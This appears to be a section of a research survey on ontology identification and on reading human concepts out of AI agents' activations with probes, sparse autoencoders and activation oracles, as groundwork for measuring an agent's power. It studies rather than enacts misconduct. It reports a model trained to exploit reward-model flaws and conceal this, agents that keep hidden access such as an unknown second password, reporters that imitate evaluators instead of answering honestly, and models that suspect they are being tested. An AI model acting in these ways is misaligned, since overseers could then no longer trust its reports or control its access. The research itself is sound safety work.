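Ontology identification, the search for what in a system's model corresponds to a given human concept, first came up in work on goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, and its new model may contain no atoms. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis because the agent can't plan until it reinterprets its goal. Defining goals over the agent's inputs would avoid the crisis, since the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected that solution because designers care about the world, not the inputs.

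Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed ontology identification as an open technical problem. Their example is a system that people rate by how much diamond exists after it acts. Chemists can define diamond precisely, as an arrangement of atoms, but the system's world model may be any program that takes actions as input and outputs observations. Soares and Fallenstein ask how to find the atoms in such a program and which kinds of world model make this possible.

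A LessWrong article, *ontology identification*, imagines an unusually convenient model that represents each atom as a number for its type and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so a short program can count diamond by finding each 6 bonded to four other 6s. If the model later switched to protons and neutrons, the program would find no 6s. A power measure that relied on it would then show the agent losing all control over diamonds, although nothing in the world had changed. The article suggests restricting agents to models with a known structure, such as networks of causes and effects, in which an evaluator can at least look for the cause of a picture of a diamond.

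Even a successful translation involves judgements of value. The article discusses whether an agent that values diamonds should count those made of carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Backups can require the same kind of judgement. Suppose the agent's model represents them as ten fragments on different disks. Any six restore the files at once, and any five restore them after months of expert work. People who say "the backups exist" have never had to decide whether five fragments are enough, and the agent's measured power depends on the answer.

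In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) treat ontology identification as a special case of getting a model to report what it knows. They picture human concepts and the model's variables as two networks, and expect each human concept to be some function of the model's variables. For example, a person may think of a diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the model records what is at every point in space. The function checks each point and returns the matching description. A power measure could use such a function as its feature map.

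The function may be much harder to find in other cases. For example, an AI system might make long-range forecasts from principles of sociology that don't involve individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and may not look like concepts to a person.

### A map between two models

De Blanc proposed a way to find the translation automatically for small models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, which produces a sensor reading. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ lists the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ lists the probability of each reading in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ share the same actions and readings but may have different states.

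The translation $\varphi$ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. If $U$ assigns a utility to each old state, the composition $U \circ \varphi$ assigns each new state the expected utility of its translation. A second map $\psi$ goes from the old model to the new. De Blanc chooses the pair so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible, which means minimising

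$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \varphi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big).$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns. The product $\psi T_0^x \varphi$ translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict the effect of action $x$, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's prediction, $T_1^x$. The terms with $A$ require the two models to agree on sensor readings.

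De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, which got stuck in several inferior solutions, found this translation as the best of ten runs:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
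|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about ½ each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old goal assigned a utility of 1 to cell 4 and 0 to the rest. After translation, only cell 5 has a utility of 1, so the agent still heads for the right end.

De Blanc did not apply the method to power. One way to adapt it is to translate a set of goals instead of a single utility function. Suppose the old model has one goal for each of its four cells, and the agent can settle in any cell, with no discounting for the time it takes. In the new model, each goal's value is the probability that the agent's cell translates into the cell the goal names. The agent can fully achieve any of the four goals, by settling in cell 1, 2, 4 or 5, so its individual power is still $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Counting the new cells directly would give $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. POWER stays at 4/5 instead of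 rising to 5/6, because the reward in cell 3 is the average of two other cells' rewards and so can't be higher than both. The same translation would remove Heitzig and Potham's difficulty with more detailed models. Seven folders for the backups would all translate into "kept", so a person who could keep or delete the backups would have 1 bit of power, regardless of the number of folders in the model.

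The adaptation also has a flaw, which is that individual power treats uncertainty about the translation like randomness in the world. Suppose doors close on both sides of the agent. In cell 2, it fully achieves one goal and none of the others, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. In cell 3, it half achieves two goals, which gives −1 bit, even though the agent is equally stuck in both cells. An evaluator would need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, for instance by calculating a score for each plausible translation.

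Because de Blanc's criterion uses only the structure of the two models, it also can't recover distinctions that have no effect on readings or on what happens next. In Armstrong's bucket of water example, the old model might have one state for water from a husband's last bath and another for ordinary bathwater, though the two look and behave alike. Swapping these states in the translation leaves the score unchanged, so the search can't distinguish the right translation from the swapped one.

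De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's search finds the best translation available, which may still be a poor one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, instead ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's, whatever concepts the other uses. Their agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same data, which consists of at least two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the data with a latent variable, which neither agent observes directly. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. The theorem uses three conditions:

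- *Agreement on observables.* Both models assign the same probability to every possible value of the data.
- *Mediation.* Once the latent is known, the parts of the data are independent: $P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda]$. The latent accounts for everything the parts have in common.
- *Redundancy.* Each part of the data is enough to work out the latent: $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

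A latent that satisfies both the mediation and redundancy conditions is a natural latent. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is a standard example. If two small regions of the gas are some distance apart, measuring either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region reveal almost nothing more about those in the other, so temperature also mediates.

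Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both of their latents mediate. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, for every latent Bob might use, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ is also redundant.

Redundancy is sufficient because, for any fixed value of Bob's latent, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Each value of Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Bob might describe the gas by the average energy of its molecules or by a complete list of the molecules in one region, and Alice could calculate the temperature from either.

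Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob can choose strange latents. He could use $X_1$ itself, which mediates trivially because once $X_1$ is known, it has no remaining variation to correlate with $X_2$. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition, and no weaker condition gives the same guarantee.

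The guarantee picks out natural latents only among latents that mediate. As a reader noted in a comment on the LessWrong post about the paper, this assumption is necessary. A constant, for example, is a function of every latent but explains nothing. This is good news for a power measure, because a human concept on an evaluator's list only has to be redundant, as long as the agent's latent mediates. The concept doesn't have to explain everything that two parts of the data share.

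Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for that. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Alice's latent after seeing just one part of the data, and let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far Bob's latent falls short of perfect mediation. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once Bob's is known is then at most

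$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The majority result in one batch usually matches that in the other, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

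An average of this kind can hide the failures that matter in a power measure. If the backups are missing in 1% of cases, the total uncertainty about whether they exist is about 0.08 bits, so a latent that carried no information about them would still satisfy a bound of 0.12 bits. An evaluator would need a separate guarantee for rare outcomes, especially if the agent could make them common.

### Which human concepts qualify

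Whether a concept is redundant depends on how one divides the data. "The backups exist" is probably redundant if one part is a file list and another is the monthly storage bill, since one can tell from either whether the backups exist. An agent that accounts for how the list and the bill are connected must then have a latent from which an evaluator could, in principle, calculate whether the backups exist.

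Ownership is less straightforward. A car's engine and paint look the same whoever owns it, so its owner is not redundant across the car's parts, however the car is divided. The buyer's contract and the official register may both name the owner, which makes *recorded* ownership a good candidate for guaranteed translation. But the records may conflict, or a thief may have forged both. Consent seems harder still. A signature and an email can each show that someone agreed to something, but they may not show whether the person understood it or felt free to refuse. A power measure that relied on guaranteed translation could therefore cover temperature and files more safely than permission, though permission separates a routine transfer of cloud credits from a violation.

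Wentworth accepts that some human concepts may fail. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same concepts and that people mostly use these already. He expects the shared concepts to come from information that remains relevant far away, since noise wipes out most local detail. If people who use a word constantly confuse one another, that is a sign that the word has no natural concept behind it. He considers vague boundaries less of a problem. Whales share features with both fish and mammals, but people can still describe a typical fish.

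He also connects the hypothesis to measures of impact. Like Krakovna, he wants these measures to ignore air molecules, and he thinks a good definition of abstraction would specify which effects to count. He argues that AUP should pick out much the same effects, because most goals concern things far away, and only information that travels that far can affect them. If he is right, averaging over many goals would indirectly find natural abstractions, though it would still not protect the bathwater.

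A natural latent is a single variable shared by all parts of the data, but most human concepts apply to only some of what people observe. Condensation, a related theory developed by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, uses many latents at once and distinguishes them by which observed variables each contributes to (*Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat, 2026). It might therefore suit a concept like ownership better.

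### An agent that sees more than people do

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the data they share, though each may also observe other things. This is a weaker assumption than full agreement, but a capable agent could still violate it. Suppose the server program has detected that a disk will fail tonight. It predicts that tomorrow's list of files will be empty, while the engineer predicts a full one. The two no longer agree on the observables, so the theorem doesn't apply. An evaluator could compare their predictions from before the program used its extra information, but this doesn't help if the program is better at predicting from the same information.

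*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) studies translation between two agents who are aware of different things. It sets out three conditions for an ideal translation and proves that they hold exactly when both agents' languages are incomplete descriptions of one larger set of states. One condition requires the translation to preserve negation only as far as the difference in awareness allows. The result describes what a good translation would look like, but people can't write down the larger set of states if they are unaware of part of it.

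The untranslated part may contain dangerous abilities. Suppose the program can encrypt the backups and discard the key, and the evaluator's only concept is whether the files exist. Encrypted files still exist, so the score stays the same when the program destroys their contents. Translation therefore misses whatever the list of human concepts omits, but an evaluator can measure how much is left out. The program that controls both the log's format (2 bits) and the backups (1 bit) keeps only 1 of its 3 bits of empowerment after translation into "backups exist". The other 2 bits are harmless here, but from a large remainder an evaluator could at least learn that the agent controls something nobody has named.

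### Covering human features

A translation need not match whole states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a person's ontology as a list of feature strengths. A function $\lambda$ assigns each course of events $\xi$ one number for each human feature, and another function $\hat\lambda$ does the same for the features in an AI system's representation. A linear ontology translation is a linear function $\Psi$ such that

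$$\Psi\big(\hat\lambda(\xi)\big) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every } \xi.$$

Each human feature is then a weighted sum of the AI system's features. For example, suppose the system has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first is 1 if there is a copy of the backups on the first disk and 0 otherwise, and the second is the same for the second disk. The number of copies is $x_1 + x_2$, so the translation covers it. But no weighted sum gives "at least one copy exists", because both weights would have to be 1 for a single copy to give 1, and two copies would then give 2. The system's representation covers this concept only if it has a further feature, such as $x_1x_2$, which is 1 when both copies exist. The concept is then $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. A representation can therefore contain all the necessary information and still not cover a simple human concept in this sense.

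Lang and Forré also model what people believe, because they want to learn from human feedback even when the people giving it have misunderstood what an AI system did. The same $\Psi$ should therefore reproduce the feature strengths that a person infers from what they observe, including mistaken ones. If a dashboard still shows a green tick after the backups are deleted, the true strength of "backups exist" is 0, but the strength the engineer infers is close to 1. A power measure should use the true strengths. If it used the inferred ones, an agent that could change the dashboard would appear to control the backups, and a hidden deletion would not count as an outcome.

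Nobody has to write down the human features if the AI system's representation already covers them. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representation of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. This proposal is speculative, and the foundation model would have the limits of a separate encoder unless it were itself the agent being measured.

### If the concepts don't match

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) describes a world in which translation mostly fails, because AI systems' concepts are so alien that a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit inside the system. Interpretability research would then find only weak correlations with human concepts, and these would break down in new situations. Wentworth's theorem with Lorell doesn't exclude this, because it guarantees that a function exists without limiting its length.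 Wentworth gives about a 10–20% chance that AI systems will have such alien concepts where it matters. He and Lorell expect a better outcome partly because separately trained networks often seem to develop similar representations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic, replied that whether an AI shares a human concept depends on the kind of concept. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and the least on concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, "easy to understand" reflects how much effort something takes a person. A system that never experiences effort might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. If Yudkowsky is right, measures of power face a particular difficulty, because they are entirely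 about what an agent can do.

Readers disagreed about which concepts have meanings that don't depend on the speaker. One listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". Another objected that a Catholic priest might say a couple with an annulment had never been married, while others would say they had. Ownership and consent raise similar disputes. A third argued that even these concepts should appear in a capable system, because people act on them and the system has to predict people. Having the concepts would not make the system share human values, but a power measure doesn't require shared values.

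An AI system can understand a human concept without using it to choose actions. This is the reply to a broader objection, that today's language models already discuss human concepts fluently, so a more capable system could translate for us. An evaluator could describe each outcome to it and ask whether a person would say that the backups exist. But suppose the system models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict an engineer's answer by simulating the engineer, while choosing its own actions by calculations in which backups never appear. Its answers might all be correct and still reveal little about which outcomes it distinguishes when it acts.

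Correct answers may be enough for a measure of possible damage, which has to count even outcomes that the agent doesn't represent. But the system learned to give those answers in situations where people could check them. Elsewhere, it has to rely on its own stand-in for human judgement, which may differ from what people would actually judge. A power measure depends heavily on that stand-in because the measure covers everything an agent could bring about, and most of those outcomes never happen, so people can't inspect them.

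## Can human concepts be read out of the agent?

A theorem such as the one on natural latents can guarantee that a translation exists, but an evaluator still has to find it in the network. Evaluators can look for it with concept extraction, a group of interpretability methods that search for concepts inside a trained network. These methods work on activations, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that a network's layers produce as it processes an input. Each layer of a language model produces one vector for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads.

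Let $h(s)$ be the activation vector an evaluator records when the agent is in state $s$. Concept extraction supplies a function $g$ that turns this vector into a description, so the feature map is $\varphi(s) = g(h(s))$. A power measure has to apply this map to every outcome the agent could bring about. For example, the evaluator might place the server program in copies of the server, one for each possible final state, and record the program's activations in each.

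### Supervised probes

A supervised probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for "the backups exist", an evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Collect many situations in which people know whether the backups exist, and label each one 1 or 0.
2. Run the agent in these situations and record $h$.
3. Find a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ for which $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to the label, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
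4. Test the result on situations of a different kind.

A probe learns from labels for a human concept and produces a direction $w$ in the space of activations. A power measure can then use the probe as a feature map, which describes a state $s$ as "backups exist" when $w \cdot h(s) + b$ is positive and "no backups" otherwise.

Small errors in a probe can have a large effect on the score. Suppose the program can keep or delete the backups at will, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, and the probe misreads one outcome in ten at random. The measured empowerment is then

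$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

A probe with 90% accuracy therefore hides almost half of the program's control. With 99% accuracy, the score is 0.92 bits.

Systematic errors can also make an agent appear to have control that it lacks, as the misleading dashboard would. If the list of files always matched the disk in the labelled situations, the probe may have learned to respond to the list. The program might be able to edit that list without touching the backups.

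An ordinary probe finds only the categories in its labels. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, changed the method to draw out a network's own categories. Their probe learns to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, but has to reach the answer through 32 classes that nobody has named:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i \cdot x}\Big)$$

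Here $x$ represents the phrase and $W_i$ holds the weights for class $i$. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage the probe to use many classes and to assign each phrase clearly to one of them. When Michael and colleagues applied the probe to ELMo, an early language model, it formed a class for people, although the labels never mentioned people. With BERT, another early model, it grouped people with countries and nationalities but kept dates separate. In both models, it separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones. An evaluator could use such a probe on the results of server operations to see which outcomes the agent's features group together, before deciding which human concepts to look for.

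### Sparse autoencoders

With a sparse autoencoder, the features come first and the names afterwards. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few active features at a time:

$$z = a(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $z$ gives each feature's strength, and the function $a$ keeps these strengths non-negative. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. People or language models then label each feature after looking at the texts on which it is active. Because the input is the agent's own activations, this is a way to read the agent's features, unlike using a separate encoder to describe the world.

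A power measure would gain a long list of candidate outcomes, including some that no designer would have thought of. But the list depends on arbitrary choices made during training.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a partner in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, had 32,768 features each and shared 42% of them. Those for the larger Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 each and shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other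 eight. Some of these had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss features that people would understand. Whether an evaluator finds a feature for "the backups exist" may therefore depend on the seed.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the features form a unique and complete list of indivisible units. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed information altogether. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many features break down into others. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

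One of their illustrations has direct consequences for measured power. Suppose a network represents objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active feature per object instead of two. Now suppose an agent can give an object any colour and any shape:

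| Measure | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over all features together | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Individual power, one goal per feature | 2.58 bits | 3.17 bits |
| POWER, one random weight per feature | 0.75 | 0.90 |

For POWER, the reward is the average weight of the active features, with each weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Empowerment stays the same because both autoencoders distinguish all nine objects. The other two measures change because they treat each feature as a possible goal for the agent.

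Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly answer the findings on random seeds. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, but most reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none. The unstable features mattered much less to the network. Removing them did less damage to the autoencoders' reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The labels of unstable features also tended to describe superficial patterns such as word fragments, while stable features more often stood for phrases and broader meanings.

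The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, as two maps can use different axes for the same territory. This helps when measuring empowerment, because changing the axes can't change how much information the whole region carries about an agent's actions. It helps less when an evaluator needs one particular axis to represent the backups.

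Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. This method may still miss rare events, because unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. Leaving out a rarely active feature has little effect on average performance, even if the feature marks an important event such as the deletion of every backup.

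Reconstruction quality is a weak guide to whether a sparse autoencoder has found the true features. In a test on synthetic data whose true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features.

Autoencoders have also done poorly when researchers already know which concept they want to detect. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that probes using sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of user prompts. Partly for this reason, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues expected autoencoders to help in certain difficult settings, but reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that adding them to a set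 of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement there. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the DeepMind team's broader move away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards methods that researchers can validate on concrete tasks.

A linear probe is therefore the better choice for a concept already on the evaluator's list. The negative results are less relevant to finding outcomes that nobody has listed, because a probe needs labels and so can't be used to start that search.

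### Models that describe activations in words

A third approach is to train a language model to put activations into words, as activation oracles do by answering questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model they want to study. They leave a gap in the copy's prompt, add the recorded activation vector there, and follow it with a question such as "Is this statement true?" They train the copy on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words before or after the recorded passage.

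The tests went well beyond this training. In one, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. The oracles equalled or beat every other method on three of the four kinds of test.

An evaluator could ask an oracle whether the backups exist, without labelling any examples. But an oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. They wrote training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone and made several other changes, which together raised their overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Their oracles still often invented details. On the secret-word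 task, accepting an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that standard. A power measure that followed this rule could leave most outcomes without a description. Extra training on specific tasks never made the oracles better than linear probes.

Natural language autoencoders need no questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes them as using ordinary English in place of a learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two language models together. One turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other turns the text back into a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average squared distance $\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$. This objective does not require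 the text to make sense, so both models first train on Claude's summaries of the passages that produced the activations.

In the strongest test, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores AI answers, and to conceal this. An automated auditor had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help; they had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

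The result depended on which layer of the network Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits but never the underlying motive. If a description from one layer doesn't mention the backups, the agent may still represent them in another.

The descriptions also contain many false details. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a passage were true, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. "The program has a working password for the backup disk" is a claim about a specific detail. Compute is another obstacle, since each description takes about 500 tokens. Describing one activation for each of the 4,096 final states in the earlier example with ten status lights would take about two million tokens, whereas a probe needs only one weighted sum per state.

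An evaluator would also have to choose which model to train as the describer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a model generally learns to explain its own internals better than another model does, even a much more capable one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) disputes that this is evidence of introspection, because a model already works in its own activation space, while another model first has to learn how that space relates to its own. The practical advantage is the same either way, so a copy of the agent is a sensible starting point.

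### When a good match misleads

Suppose the server program's network only passes the text of a file list from layer to layer, and nothing it computes depends on whether the list includes backups. A powerful enough decoder could still read that text from the activations and always report correctly whether the backups exist, but the decoder would be making the distinction, not the program.

Michael and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem, in which a powerful probe with enough data does equally well on different networks. Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2025. If the map can be any nonlinear function, researchers can match almost any network to almost any algorithm, even if they also require that changing the network's activations alters its output as the algorithm predicts.

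Such a match does little harm in a measure of possible damage, but it would inflate a measure of what the agent can deliberately pursue. Restricting the map to weighted sums reduces the problem but can miss concepts the agent does have. In the earlier example of backup copies on two disks, a linear probe can detect that at least one copy exists by checking whether the sum of the two features is above one half. It can't detect that exactly one copy exists, because no single threshold separates a sum of 1 from both 0 and 2. A small nonlinear probe could, but the evaluator would then have to judge how much of the concept the probe computed itself instead of reading it from the agent.

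Comparing a trained autoencoder with a deliberately meaningless version helps with that judgement. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and found that these versions were as interpretable as fully trained ones. Features that people can label are therefore weak evidence that training has found the network's own units.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that these autoencoders can mislead similarly, using Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. Claude deliberately wrote false summaries for the autoencoder's initial training. After full training, the autoencoder explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, which may be enough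 to rebuild much of the vector. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the description is true. Training did remove irrelevant additions, such as a love of Carthage that Claude had worked into every summary.

Interventions provide stronger evidence when the map is not too flexible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's plan to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and edited it to be about a mouse. They converted both texts into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended the rhyme to fit the mouse.

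### What the agent knows and what people would conclude

Even an accurate probe or oracle may have learned the wrong concept, because its training labels come from people. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe this problem for a reporter, a model that answers questions about what an AI system knows. People train the reporter on questions they can answer themselves. It might learn to translate the system's knowledge into human terms, or it might learn to work out what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Both methods give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them.

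A power measure would run into this with the question "Does the program now control the backups?" Engineers can see which passwords the program officially has, and answer accordingly:

| Situation | Truth | Engineers' conclusion | Translator | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the program has a password | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: engineers have revoked its only password | No | No | No | No |
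| Later: the program has a second password that nobody knows about | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the last situation, the program has 1 bit of empowerment over the backups. With the imitator's answer, the measure would give it 0.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an agent that answers the questions itself, and represent its environment as a network of variables connected by cause and effect. Here $Y$ is the true answer, $D$ the agent's answer and $E$ the evaluator's best guess at the truth. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is the value of $Y$ that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world.

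The impossibility theorem makes these assumptions:

- The evaluator is right in every training situation but makes mistakes in at least one kind of situation outside training.
- Training is indifferent between agents that do as well as possible in all the training situations, so it may produce any of them.
- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.

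Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals. One rewards the answer that is most likely to be true, and the other rewards the answer that the evaluator will give. These answers are always the same in training, so both goals favour the same behaviour there. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere, including outside training, does as well as possible in every training situation, so training cannot rule it out. When the evaluator is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake.

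A second theorem covers evaluators whose mistakes during training the agent can learn to predict. Suppose some of the training situations involved a second password, and the engineers always answered "no" in them. Every agent that earned the highest possible reward would then learn to answer "no" too, even if its own model implied "yes". This result holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answers affect only its reward. That condition limits how far the result applies to a power measure, since engineers would presumably act on the answers.

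The impossibility theorem leaves open how likely training is to produce an imitator, and it doesn't apply to training methods that favour one kind of agent over another. Christiano and colleagues considered favouring reporters that need less computation, because imitating a person's reasoning may take more work than reading out a variable. But they also found cases in which reading out the variable would be slower. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback during training. The theorem concerns feedback that depends only on behaviour, so training that uses the model's internals can fall outside it.

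Looking inside the program isn't enough by itself, however, because a probe trained on the engineers' labels has the same ambiguity as the reporter. One direction in the program's activations may represent "I can delete the backups" and another "the engineers think I can", and both fit every label. Researchers might distinguish them by changing each one. Changing the first should affect whether the program tries to delete the backups when given a reason to, while changing the second should mainly affect what it tells the engineers.

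Natural language autoencoders are promising for this purpose because they don't need labels for the question being asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. They flagged a transcript if any of 50 descriptions contained such a sign. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

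Nobody could check these descriptions against the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect those beliefs, for example by making the test prompts more realistic. The signs of suspicion then became less common or stayed about the same. The researchers caution that the rates are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

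The backups allow a similar check. One team could secretly give the program a second password while the engineers who write the labels see no change. If the read-out then changed from "no" to "yes", it would be tracking the program's access rather than the engineers' opinion. Such tests can cover only the kinds of hidden access that somebody thinks to create.

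## Do learned features track what people care about?

An evaluator who can't find human concepts in a network could still compute a power score from its learned features without naming them. The score would make sense to people only if the features change when something important changes, such as the loss of backups, and stay nearly the same when only the wording of a log changes. Features can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

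The most detailed evidence comes from EELMA, the method for scoring agents that read and write text, but EELMA uses an encoder separate from the agent. Evidence about agents' own features comes mostly from games.

### How EELMA scores an agent

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner measure a quantity they call effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\big]$$

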